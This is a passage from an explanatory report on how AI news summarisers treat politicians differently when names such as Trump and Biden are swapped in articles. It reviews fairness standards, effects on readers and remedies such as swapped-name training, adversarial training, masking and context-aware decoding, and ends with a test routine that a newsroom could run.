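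Replacing a name can make a true article false. In the altered articles, "The Art of the Deal" is a book about Biden, and Biden faces a second impeachment trial although he never had a first. A model that has learned about both men may summarise an altered article differently because it contradicts what the model learned.

One of BART's summaries shows how hard such a reaction is to judge. BART's summary of an opinion piece about Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman, begins with her support for the QAnon conspiracy theory. When Biden's name replaces Trump's in the article, the summary begins with her endorsement by "Vice President Joe Biden". The wrong title is a fault, but the new opening may not be. The original presumably mentioned Trump's support for her, which was hardly news. Support from Biden would be extraordinary, and an editor who believed the altered article might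 also put it first.

It is unclear what a summariser should do with a false article. *FaithBench* (2024), which tests whether summaries stick to their sources, gives the example of a passage in which water has a smell. A summary that calls water odourless is true but counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage. By that rule, a summariser that corrected the claim about Biden's impeachment would make an error.

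This objection doesn't excuse every difference. The models' training text ended before Biden became president, so an article altered to make Trump president in 2021 may fit what they learned better than the original does. PEGASUS also wrote "Vice President-elect Joe Biden" when it summarised an unaltered article.

Later research has tried to separate the effect of a name from disbelief. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) gave seven current models pairs of prompts about imaginary breaches of international law. In one prompt country A attacks country B, and in the other they swap roles. The scenarios are set in the future, so they cannot contradict a past event. A judge model scored the difference between the two answers from 0 to 15.

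The researchers also tested fictional countries and pairs without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany. For comparison, they measured how much the answers changed when they only reworded the prompt's opening sentence. Swapping countries in conflict or political tension changed the answers by 1.24 points more than rewording did, compared with 0.57 points more for the other pairs. The countries' identities therefore affect the answers beyond ordinary inconsistency.

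Part of the effect arises because a model treats a scenario as implausible for one country but not the other. One Qwen model rejected the scenario for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of the pairs involving conflict or tension. Its average score fell from 4.96 to 3.27 when the researchers left out pairs with such rejections. Abboud and colleagues acknowledge that their controls cannot fully separate a scenario's plausibility from other learned associations. Zhou and Tan had no such controls, so an unknown share of the differences they found may arise because a model treated an article as implausible.

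### What a summariser may know about a person

The first premise is too strict if it rules out all background knowledge, because human writers use background knowledge too. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* gives the example of a BBC article about the race for mayor of London. The BBC's summary and one written by a GPT model both add the year, 2016, which the article does not mention. The paper defends additions that are true and improve the summary, though it notes that researchers disagree. But more than 90% of what its models added from outside the articles was wrong.

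That figure dates from 2020. A year later, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) found in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* that much of the added content was true and could provide useful background. In the 2026 audit *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, the source did not fully support about one summary sentence in six, mainly because of imprecise wording and added context, which was usually accurate. The researchers estimate that fewer than 1% of all sentences contained made-up claims. The case for allowing background knowledge is therefore stronger now than it was for PEGASUS and BART.

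Two good summaries could differ in the party as well as the name, because a foreign reader may need to know that Biden is a Democrat and Trump a Republican. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, that treating groups identically is sometimes a factual mistake. For example, a model would be wrong to treat men and women alike when describing the US military draft, which applies only to men. Of the 37 fairness tests they reviewed, 32 were based on the assumption that a model should treat groups alike.

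They therefore measure whether a model distinguishes between groups when it should and whether it does so only then. By analogy, a summariser should give Trump and Biden different titles in an article from 2018, when only Trump was president, but the same title when the article presents each as president.

Zhou and Tan accept that representing politicians differently may be a sign of a nuanced model, but add that this "does not automatically justify all differences". Background knowledge is a good reason for a difference if it is true when the article appears, helps the reader and applies equally to both people. Naming the party meets this test if the summariser does it for both Trump and Biden. But nothing about the two men explains why signing a memorandum on cyber defences should matter only when Biden does it.

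### Equal space or a faithful share

Researchers use two main standards to decide whether a summariser treats groups fairly. One requires the summary to represent groups equally. The other, which Steen and Markert prefer, requires the summary to reflect its source without adding to any bias the source has. They argue that equal representation would force a summariser to counteract bias in the source, making the summary less faithful and probably less useful. They do not claim that their standard suits every purpose.

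Huang and colleagues give the example of a source made up of two left-leaning articles, one centrist article and one right-leaning article. A proportional summary would give half its content to the left and a quarter each to the centre and the right, while an equal summary would give each a third. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) uses the proportional standard in its tests because a summary is meant to condense its source. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018) offers methods for both and does not favour either.

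For a single article, faithfulness is the better standard because the reader wants to know what that article contains. The choice is harder with several articles, because the proportions may only reflect which outlets a system happened to collect. Adding two more left-leaning articles to Huang's example would raise the left's proportional share from a half to two-thirds, even if the new articles repeated what was already there. Equal shares avoid this but could give a fringe group as much space as a major party.

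Equal representation can also hide the kind of bias that name replacement detects. Suppose that articles about Trump name him ten times on average and articles about Biden name him eight times. A summariser that plays down Trump, keeping a tenth of his mentions but an eighth of Biden's, will name both men equally often, once per summary on average.

### What political neutrality can mean

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025), which concerns chat models, argues that complete neutrality cannot exist because the political centre is itself a position and silence favours the stronger side. *Clash of Languages* (2026), also on chat models, finds that the neutral point on AI regulation varies about three times as much between prompting languages as between models.

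Fisher and colleagues propose approximations instead. The one closest to the name-replacement test is "uniform neutrality":

$$M(x \mid K) \approx M(x \mid L)$$

A model's response to a request should not change with circumstances that should make no difference, such as the user's home state. A model that expresses a feeling about Trump should express a similar one about Obama. As Fisher and colleagues point out, consistent answers can still be biased. For example, a summariser that added the same insult to every president's name would pass a name-replacement test.

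Some definitions of neutrality conflict with faithfulness. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) favours answers that people on different sides approve of equally. It does not treat equal approval as the right measure in every case, but predicts that the criterion will push models towards factual answers. A faithful summary of a fierce attack on Trump would probably still fail, because his supporters would like it less than his opponents would. The same summary might well count as neutral under *NewsBench* (2026), which judges a response together with the request and requires a model to carry out specific instructions faithfully.

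Attribution can reduce this conflict. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which compares two online encyclopedias, bases its definition on Wikipedia's rules, which include separating facts from opinions. A summary can follow that rule by attributing an attack to its writer, without softening it or presenting it as fact.

Summarising still involves choosing how much of the tone to keep. In the browser audit, the tools toned down 56.1% of articles that expressed anger. The researchers see possible benefits in this, since hostile news can polarise people or drive them away from politics, but also a loss, because tone can convey how urgent or important an event is.

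### Four kinds of difference

An invented quotation or author is an error on any of these views. When PEGASUS attributes an opinion to Ruben Navarrette, whom the article never mentions, it fails both the strict standard of faithfulness and the looser one, which allows only true additions. Even if Navarrette held that opinion, he did not express it in the article. If such errors were equally common for Trump and Biden, the model would pass a test of equal treatment, but the summaries would still be unacceptable.

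A wrong title that does not appear in the source is also an error on any view. "Vice President-elect Joe Biden" was both unsupported and false in January 2021. But if the researchers put a false title into the source, such as "former Vice President Donald Trump", a strictly faithful summariser may repeat it, while one meant to be truthful should leave it out.

An omitted name is harder to judge because a summary has to leave out most of an article, and one that reports the attacks on companies but not the president's memorandum can still be reasonable. If summaries consistently name one politician more often than another, that is a fault by Steen and Markert's standard, since the altered articles give both men the same prominence. The gap matters less where a summary still refers to Trump as "the president". With real articles, the two standards can conflict, because equal representation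 may require naming one politician less often than his prominence in the news would justify.

Whether the word "administration" is appropriate depends even more on the context. Zhou and Tan cite the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Lawrence Lessig, who distinguish the president from the administration and the perceived authority of one from that of the other. If an agency acted without the president, "the administration" may be accurate and "Trump" misleading. A faithful summariser should follow the article, while equal representation would require it to use "administration" at similar rates for each president.

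The more common wording is not always better. In an article about Biden's plans for economic aid before he took office, PEGASUS wrote that "the administration" had begun talks with Democrats. If this meant Biden's team, the word was premature. Zhou and Tan count accurate and inaccurate uses together, so their results show that "administration" is associated with Biden's name but not which uses are faults.

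### Effects on readers

Slanted summaries can change opinions even when their facts are correct. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 people read summaries of the 1919 Seattle general strike and student protests in 1968. The summaries came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote a default version, a liberal one and a conservative one. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, and the researchers scored those opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

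| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

The default summaries made opinions slightly more liberal, although nobody had asked for a slant. If opinions are roughly normally distributed, a random reader of the default version would be more liberal than a random reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The conservative version had a significant effect only on readers who were already conservative. Karell told AlphaGalileo, a science news service, that the effects were "modest but could compound" with frequent use, which the experiment did not test.

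Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, found larger effects with openly one-sided summaries. They showed 2,004 people mock search results on disputed health issues, either without an AI summary or with one that stressed benefits or harms. Each kind of summary moved attitudes in its own direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the benefit and harm groups ended up about half a standard deviation apart. Both groups had read a summary, so the gap between them must come from its stance.

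Readers may be less easily influenced if they suspect a slant. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive in conversation when people had first read a warning that it was biased against their party. Someone who reads a single summary gets no such warning and cannot see how the text would have differed with another name.

None of these experiments changed only a politician's name. Many of the differences that Zhou and Tan found, such as "the president" in place of "Biden", are much smaller than a choice between benefits and harms. Readers may not respond to such small differences, since Feroz and Kunst found that small changes to headlines did not affect conservatives' trust. A false title or an omitted accusation could matter more because it changes what readers learn about a politician.

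## Ways to reduce the effect and what they cost

Developers can try to reduce the effect of a name in four places: in training, in the text the model receives, in the way it picks each word, and in the prompt. Most remedies lower the quality of the summaries, which studies usually measure with ROUGE, the overlap with a human-written reference. For ROUGE-1, precision, P, is the share of the summary's single words that also occur in the reference, and recall, R, is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the summary. Studies often combine the two and multiply the result by 100:

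$$\text{ROUGE-1} = 100 \times \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

ROUGE-L works in a similar way but counts the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

A false summary can score high if it shares most of its words with the reference. If the reference is "President Biden signed orders to speed up vaccine distribution", a summary that adds "Vice" at the front scores 95, while "The president signed orders to get doses out faster" is accurate but scores 44. A remedy that works can also lower a model's score. Many XSum references contain facts that are missing from the article, so a model that stops guessing will match fewer of their words.

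### Training on swapped names

Replacing names in the fine-tuning examples can weaken the link a model has learned between a name and a fact. Song, Park and colleagues (2024) did this for PEGASUS and BART in *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models*. They chose names that appeared in both an article and its reference summary, and checked that the pretrained model had learned something about them. One check replaced the article with a single full stop and measured the probability the model still gave the name at its place in the summary. They then replaced the name in both texts with another of the same type. If "Daniel Radcliffe" became "Rupert Grint", "Radcliffe" alone became "Grint". The model could then predict the name in the summary only by taking it from the article.

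To test the result, they compare how probable the correct name is in the summary of a real article and in that of an altered one:

$$M_{CL} = P(\text{original name} \mid \text{original article}) - P(\text{new name} \mid \text{altered article})$$

A score of 0 means that the model follows the altered article as readily as the real one. The table shows the results on XSum:

| Model | Fine-tuning | Drop in probability | ROUGE-L |
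|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS | Standard | 0.734 | 36.36 |
| PEGASUS | With swapped names | 0.132 | 35.69 |
| BART | Standard | 0.752 | 34.83 |
| BART | With swapped names | 0.113 | 33.81 |

This is a large improvement for a loss of one point of ROUGE-L or less. Filtering the training data, which removes reference summaries with unsupported names, lowered PEGASUS's ROUGE-L further, to 34.89, and reduced the drop in probability only to 0.681. However, Song and colleagues built the test articles with the same procedure as the extra training examples, so the models had already been trained on examples like those in the test.

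For politicians, the method should help with titles as well as names. Swapping Biden's name with others in old articles teaches the model that many people can be "Vice President" and that he can hold other offices. Nobody appears to have tested this. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) provides similar examples with swapped names for newer models, but they are for training models to answer questions from documents rather than to summarise.

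### Adversarial training

Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025), in *AdvSumm*, disturb the model's vectors instead of the names. After the encoder has turned an article into vectors e, the training program shifts every number in them slightly, in the direction that makes the reference summary less probable:

$$e' = e + \epsilon \cdot \text{sgn}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e}\right)$$

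Here 𝓛 is the training loss, and its gradient shows whether raising a given number in a vector would increase or reduce the loss. The function sgn keeps only the gradient's sign, and ε sets the size of the shift. With ε at 0.01, a value of 0.40 becomes 0.41 if the gradient is positive and 0.39 if it is negative. The model then learns to write the reference summary from the shifted vectors. A model trained to withstand the worst small shift may also react less to the shift that a different name causes.

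Gupta and colleagues tested this on the biographies with swapped names that Ladhak and colleagues had built, and on news summaries that are supposed to be neutral. For the news summaries they used the arousal score from *NeuS* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2022), which was designed to detect slanted wording. The score adds up the emotional intensity ratings of words that a dictionary rates as clearly positive or negative, leaving out any that also occur in a neutral summary written by a person. Suppose the neutral summary reads "The president ended the program" and the model writes "The president brutally ended the cherished program". If the dictionary rates the intensity of "brutally" at 0.9 and "cherished" at 0.5, the score is 1.4.

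| Model | Wrong nationality | ROUGE-1, XSum | Arousal, news | ROUGE-1, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, standard | 5.61% | 43.45 | 2.09 | 45.94 |
| BART, back-translation | 3.96% | 41.91 | 2.17 | 46.51 |
| BART, AdvSumm | 1.76% | 40.02 | 0.92 | 43.01 |
| Flan-T5, standard | 0.76% | 39.99 | 3.26 | 44.81 |
| Flan-T5, AdvSumm | 0.72% | 37.86 | 0.84 | 41.07 |

Back-translation adds paraphrases of the training articles, made by translating them into German and back. Flan-T5 is a version of T5 further trained on instructions.

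AdvSumm removed 69% of BART's nationality errors but lowered ROUGE-1 by 3.4 points. Gupta and colleagues say it maintains quality, which is a generous description given that drop. In Ladhak's study, training only BART's last decoder layer removed a similar share of errors with a similar drop in ROUGE-1, partly because the summaries copied more from the source. AdvSumm may also work partly by increasing copying, which its study did not measure. Switching to standard Flan-T5 worked better on this test, with fewer than half as many errors as BART with AdvSumm and almost the same ROUGE-1. Adding AdvSumm to Flan-T5 barely reduced nationality errors and lowered ROUGE-1 by 2.1 points.

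The arousal results need more care. Lee and colleagues checked the score by showing people from outside the United States 50 pairs of summaries and asking which was more biased. The majority agreed with the score in 80% of cases. But the score is a sum, so a model can lower it by writing less or by writing something bland. Flan-T5's results with different values of ε show the problem:

| ε | ROUGE-1 | Arousal |
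|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.81 | 3.26 |
| 0.001 | 44.38 | 2.75 |
| 0.01 | 41.07 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 14.52 | 0.45 |

The last model is the least biased by this measure, but its summaries are nearly useless. The score also misses slant that does not depend on emotional words. For an article about DACA, a programme that protects young immigrants from deportation, one model wrote the headline "Trump to End DACA", while the neutral version was "Reports Say DACA Is Over". The model's headline presents as fact what the neutral one attributes to reports, yet its positive arousal score is zero. The method also does not stop models from inventing details. In a summary of a church shooting, AdvSumm added three wounded people whom the article does not mention.

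### Contrasting and copying

Two older methods target unsupported content of any kind. *CLIFF* (2021) trains a model to tell accurate summaries from inaccurate ones. To make the inaccurate ones, a program swaps a name in a correct summary for another from the article, or blanks out a name and has a language model fill the gap. For instance, a sentence about an owl found in Flintshire becomes one about an owl found in Bettisfield. The other method, ENT, has the model copy important names from the source.

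Cheang and colleagues applied both to PEGASUS and tested them on TempoSum, their collection of articles about politicians whose offices had changed. The table gives the share of summaries of newer articles with outdated claims and with unsupported content of any kind:

| Articles | Error | PEGASUS | CLIFF | ENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | Outdated | 39.81% | 25.00% | 44.44% |
| BBC | Any unsupported | 61.11% | 41.67% | 61.11% |
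| CNN | Outdated | 3.94% | 6.30% | 3.94% |
| CNN | Any unsupported | 10.24% | 18.11% | 40.94% |

CLIFF clearly helped on BBC articles. It wrote "Prime Minister Boris Johnson" where PEGASUS had written "Prime Minister David Cameron". On CNN articles it seems to have done harm. Summaries with outdated claims rose from five to eight, which could be chance, but those with unsupported content rose from 13 to 23, which is harder to dismiss as chance.

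ENT did not help with either outlet. Cheang and colleagues suspect this is because ENT copies only what a name-recognition program finds, and such programs do not treat "the prime minister" as a name. This may explain why old titles survived, but not why unsupported content in summaries of CNN articles quadrupled.

Song and colleagues also tested CLIFF and found that it hardly changed how PEGASUS handled altered articles. The drop in probability went from 0.734 to 0.727, and ROUGE-L fell by half a point. This is probably because CLIFF puts wrong names only into summaries and leaves the articles unchanged, so the model never trains on an article that contradicts what it has learned. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation improves Factuality of Abstractive Summarization* (2022) also puts wrong names into reference summaries, marking them with a special code, and probably has the same limitation.

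### Hiding the name

A program can prevent names from affecting the summary by replacing every name with a placeholder before the model receives the text, then putting the names back in the summary. "Joe Biden met Angela Merkel" would reach the model as "PERSON1 met PERSON2".

Ordinary summarisers have had little training on text with placeholders, so Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, pretrained models from scratch on such text and compared them with ordinary models of the same size. The masked models could answer almost no factual questions without a source text, but they did better than the ordinary models when given one. In the largest run, they correctly answered 56.7% of questions about a passage, compared with 49.8% for the ordinary models, and detected unsupported answers with 80.3% accuracy, compared with 70.4%. The study did not test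 summaries, and its models were small, with at most 3 billion parameters.

Hiding a name completely is difficult. The recognition program that Cohen and colleagues used missed 10% to 13% of the names. It also gave "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" different placeholders, as if they were two people. In a political article, this kind of mistake could easily change the meaning. If a story mentions Joe Biden, Jill Biden and Donald Trump, and later just "Biden", the program may choose the wrong Biden, and the summary will then attribute one person's words to the other when the names are restored. The summariser can also mix up PERSON1 and PERSON2, and the restored summary will read as smoothly as a correct one.

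Even when a placeholder replaces a politician's name, other details can identify the person. "The 44th president" can only be Obama, and "former Vice President PERSON1 of Delaware" still identifies Biden. Removing titles would hide more, but readers need to know whether they are reading about a president or a senator.

*Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) shows how extensive anonymisation may have to be, using texts about companies. After masking a text, it tests whether the company is still identifiable. If so, a language model paraphrases the text and the test is repeated, for up to three rounds with increasingly strict instructions. The masking removes people, places, products, dates and all numbers, and a summary of an election report without dates or numbers would be of little use.

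Masking also makes the name-replacement test uninformative. If the Trump and Biden versions of an article become identical once masked, a summariser with fixed settings will produce the same summary for both. The measured effect is then zero, even if the model has identified Biden from the details and given him an outdated title in both summaries.

Replacing a name with another real one is riskier than using a placeholder. *Semantically-Aware LLM Agent to Enhance Privacy in Conversational AI Services* (2025) uses real substitutes to keep personal details from a chatbot's provider. It changes a question about the weather in Palo Alto to one about San Jose, then puts Palo Alto back into the reply "The weather in San Jose is sunny". The answer is wrong whenever the two cities have different weather. Similarly, if one politician's name is swapped for another's before summarising, the summary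 may contain associations that are false for the original politician.

An invented name has fewer associations than a real politician's. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* also tested names that GPT-4 invented to match each politician's gender, birth year and country. With these names, the models' sentiment labels became more consistent and, in most cases, slightly more accurate. The differences between left and right largely disappeared. Some bias remained because names carry other information. The models rated sentences with women's names a little more positively, and those with Russian and other non-Western names more negatively.

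This appears to be the only remedy that anyone has tested by swapping politicians' names, and the test used single sentences with a fixed choice of labels. No published study seems to have repeated Zhou and Tan's test on summaries with any remedy in place.

### Subtracting the model's expectations

Context-aware decoding changes how a model picks each word and requires no training. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model twice at every step, once with the article and once without it. They then raise the probability of words that the article makes more likely:

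$$\tilde{p}(y_t) \;\propto\; p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \left(\frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here x is the article and y_<t is the summary so far. The model receives the instruction to summarise in both runs. The fraction compares the two predictions, and its logarithm is the pointwise mutual information between the article and the next word. The method changes nothing when α is 0, and Shi and colleagues use 0.5 for summaries.

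The invented figures below illustrate the method on two kinds of error. In the upper half, the model is summarising an article about Boris Johnson, has written "Prime Minister" and must supply a first name. In the lower half, it is starting a summary of an article about President Biden.

| Summary so far | Next word | With the article | Without it | Adjusted, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Prime Minister" | "David" | 50% | 60% | 35% |
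| "Prime Minister" | "Boris" | 40% | 10% | 61% |
| "Prime Minister" | "Theresa" | 10% | 30% | 4% |
| (nothing yet) | "Vice" | 45% | 2% | 72% |
| (nothing yet) | "President" | 35% | 8% | 25% |
| (nothing yet) | "The" | 20% | 90% | 3% |

For "Boris", the calculation is 0.4 × (0.4 / 0.1)^0.5 = 0.80. The same calculation gives 0.46 for "David" and 0.06 for "Theresa". Dividing each by their total, 1.31, gives the percentages. The method corrects the error because the model also tends to write "David" after "Prime Minister" when it runs without the article, and the formula discounts that tendency.

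In the lower half, the method makes the error worse. The model habitually calls Biden "Vice President", and in English the title comes before the name. Without the source article, nothing before "Vice" indicates that the summary will be about Biden, so the model gives the word a very low probability. The formula then treats "Vice" as a word that the article strongly supports. Mentioning Biden's name in the instruction might correct this, because the run without the article would then show the same habit. Shi and colleagues did not test this case, and their models did not include PEGASUS, BART or ProphetNet.

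Context-aware decoding improved summaries of ordinary news. For the 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-L rose from 25.8 to 31.8 and an automatic score for factual accuracy rose from 76.8 to 87.8. In one example, regular decoding gave an Irish actor the first name "Pat" and an age of 82, neither of which was in the article, and context-aware decoding left both out. Part of the gain may come from less random word choice, because regular decoding in these tests picked words partly at random, while context-aware decoding also favours words that are already probable. The 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5, which had been trained to follow instructions, gained only 1.7 points of ROUGE-L, so a summariser that is already fine-tuned may gain little.

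Shi and colleagues also tested context-aware decoding on questions about documents in which a random name replaced the correct answer. LLaMA's accuracy rose from 9.6% to 37.7%, so it still usually failed to give the document's answer. *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023) applies the method to summaries that answer a particular question. The method runs the model twice for every word and requires access to its word probabilities, which many commercial services do not fully provide.

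### Neutral summaries and better prompts

The remaining methods change what the model is supposed to write. For *NeuS*, Lee and colleagues collected 3,564 news events from AllSides, each with one article from the left, one from the centre, one from the right and a neutral summary by an editor. They trained a model to write a neutral headline before the summary, because headlines show an outlet's framing clearly. For example, two headlines about the same shooting in Portland use the terms "suspect" and "Antifa-supporting gunman".

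Giving a model several articles can help it recognise one outlet's choice of words, but not an association with a politician's name. For example, three articles about Biden can all trigger the same outdated title. Lee and colleagues also found that models trained for this task sometimes invent politically biased content.

*NewsLensAI* (Maheshwari, Taploo and Khudabukhsh, 2026) extracts the important names and terms from an article and builds the prompt around them. On 1,500 articles, with Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5, this reduced invented names by about 60% and raised BERTScore, which uses word vectors to compare the meaning of two texts, from 0.80 to 0.88. The summaries also toned down articles with a strong political slant. The method should prevent added names such as Ruben Navarrette, and it might narrow the gap in how often summaries name Trump and Biden if both names always appear in the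 prompt. But it puts more weight on names, so it could strengthen whatever the model associates with them.

Prompts that simply request fairness have mixed effects. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, the study of news events covered by left, centre and right, Huang and colleagues tried four:

| Prompt | What it tells the model |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Separate facts from opinions and represent different perspectives in a balanced way |
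| Persona | You are an unbiased summarisation assistant |
| Structured | Follow a list of rules, such as representing several viewpoints and adding no opinions |
| Reference | Represent each article in proportion, given its publisher's name and political leaning |

The structured prompt gave the most consistent improvement, though the effects varied between models. It also includes an instruction to note that other views exist if an article is one-sided, which could encourage additions that the source barely supports. Two results matter more for politicians' names. All the prompts left the tone towards people and organisations almost unchanged, and in all three model families the summaries mentioned a smaller share of the people and organisations in the articles than before. A prompt for fairness can therefore make a summary more likely to leave out a politician.

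The reported loss in quality is small for most prompts. For the middle-sized models, ROUGE-1 (scored from 0 to 1) fell by 0.007 or 0.008 with the structured prompt and by 0.032 to 0.038 with the reference prompt. The exact sizes of these losses are doubtful, however. With the reference prompt, the loss is 0.037 or 0.038 for many of the Llama and Qwen models, whatever the order of the articles, and separate runs of models that choose words partly at random would normally differ more.

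Huang and colleagues also had the largest model in each family choose the fairest summary from those written by all the models in that family. This made Llama's summaries more balanced, changed little for Qwen and made Gemma's worse on most measures. The instructions to the judging model may not be neutral. They include one example of a bad summary, which praises a Democratic senator's "brilliant" bill and mocks the Republican who opposes it, but no example with the parties reversed.

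### A test that a newsroom could run

Nobody has tested these remedies by swapping politicians' names in articles and comparing the summaries, so a newsroom that wants to use one has to check it on its own articles. The following routine requires a few hundred articles and someone who can write simple programs.

1. **Choose the politicians and articles.** Take two people of the same gender who hold the same office, such as two senators, and about 500 recent articles that name one of them. Leave out articles with titles or biographical details that the swap would make false.
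2. **Make the versions.** Swap the names in every article. For articles that name both politicians, exchange the two, so that both versions contain the same names in opposite roles. Steen and Markert built their pairs in a similar way to reduce chance variation. Also make a control version that changes only the form of a name, such as "Joe Biden" to "Joseph Biden".
3. **Summarise everything with the settings in daily use.** If the system gives different answers to the same request, run each version several times.
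4. **Search for additions.** A program can list every name and title that occurs in a summary but not in its article. This would catch most invented columnists and false titles, and it can stay in use after the test.
5. **Count omissions.** Record whether each summary refers to the politician at all, by name, title or pronoun. Let a be the number of articles in which only the first politician's version does so, and b the number in which only the second's does. Then calculate

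$$z = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{a+b}}$$

With 30 articles on one side and 14 on the other, z is 2.4, a larger imbalance than chance would usually produce. Reporting both counts as well lets editors decide whether a difference of 16 articles out of 500 matters to them. Editors can then read the pairs that differ most, without knowing which version came from the original article, and look for missing accusations, changes in who is responsible and differences in tone. If the control pairs differ just as much, the summariser is unstable and the politician's identity may not be the cause. The test can then be repeated with the remedy. Including unaltered articles lets editors judge whether those summaries have become less accurate or less useful.

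Automatic scores cannot replace reading the summaries. Cheang and colleagues compared two programs that check summaries against their sources with human judgements of newer articles, and found correlations between 0.14 and 0.38. Automatic labels for tone are no more reliable. In *From Entity Mentions to Tone*, Hoxha and Qirici (2026) used a language model to label Albanian news articles as positive, neutral or negative. Its labels matched those of an established automatic system for only 59% to 62% of articles, depending on the prompt.

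The newsroom should repeat the test when its supplier changes the model and after an election. A summariser that gives every politician the right title in October can get titles wrong in January, when some of them have changed jobs.
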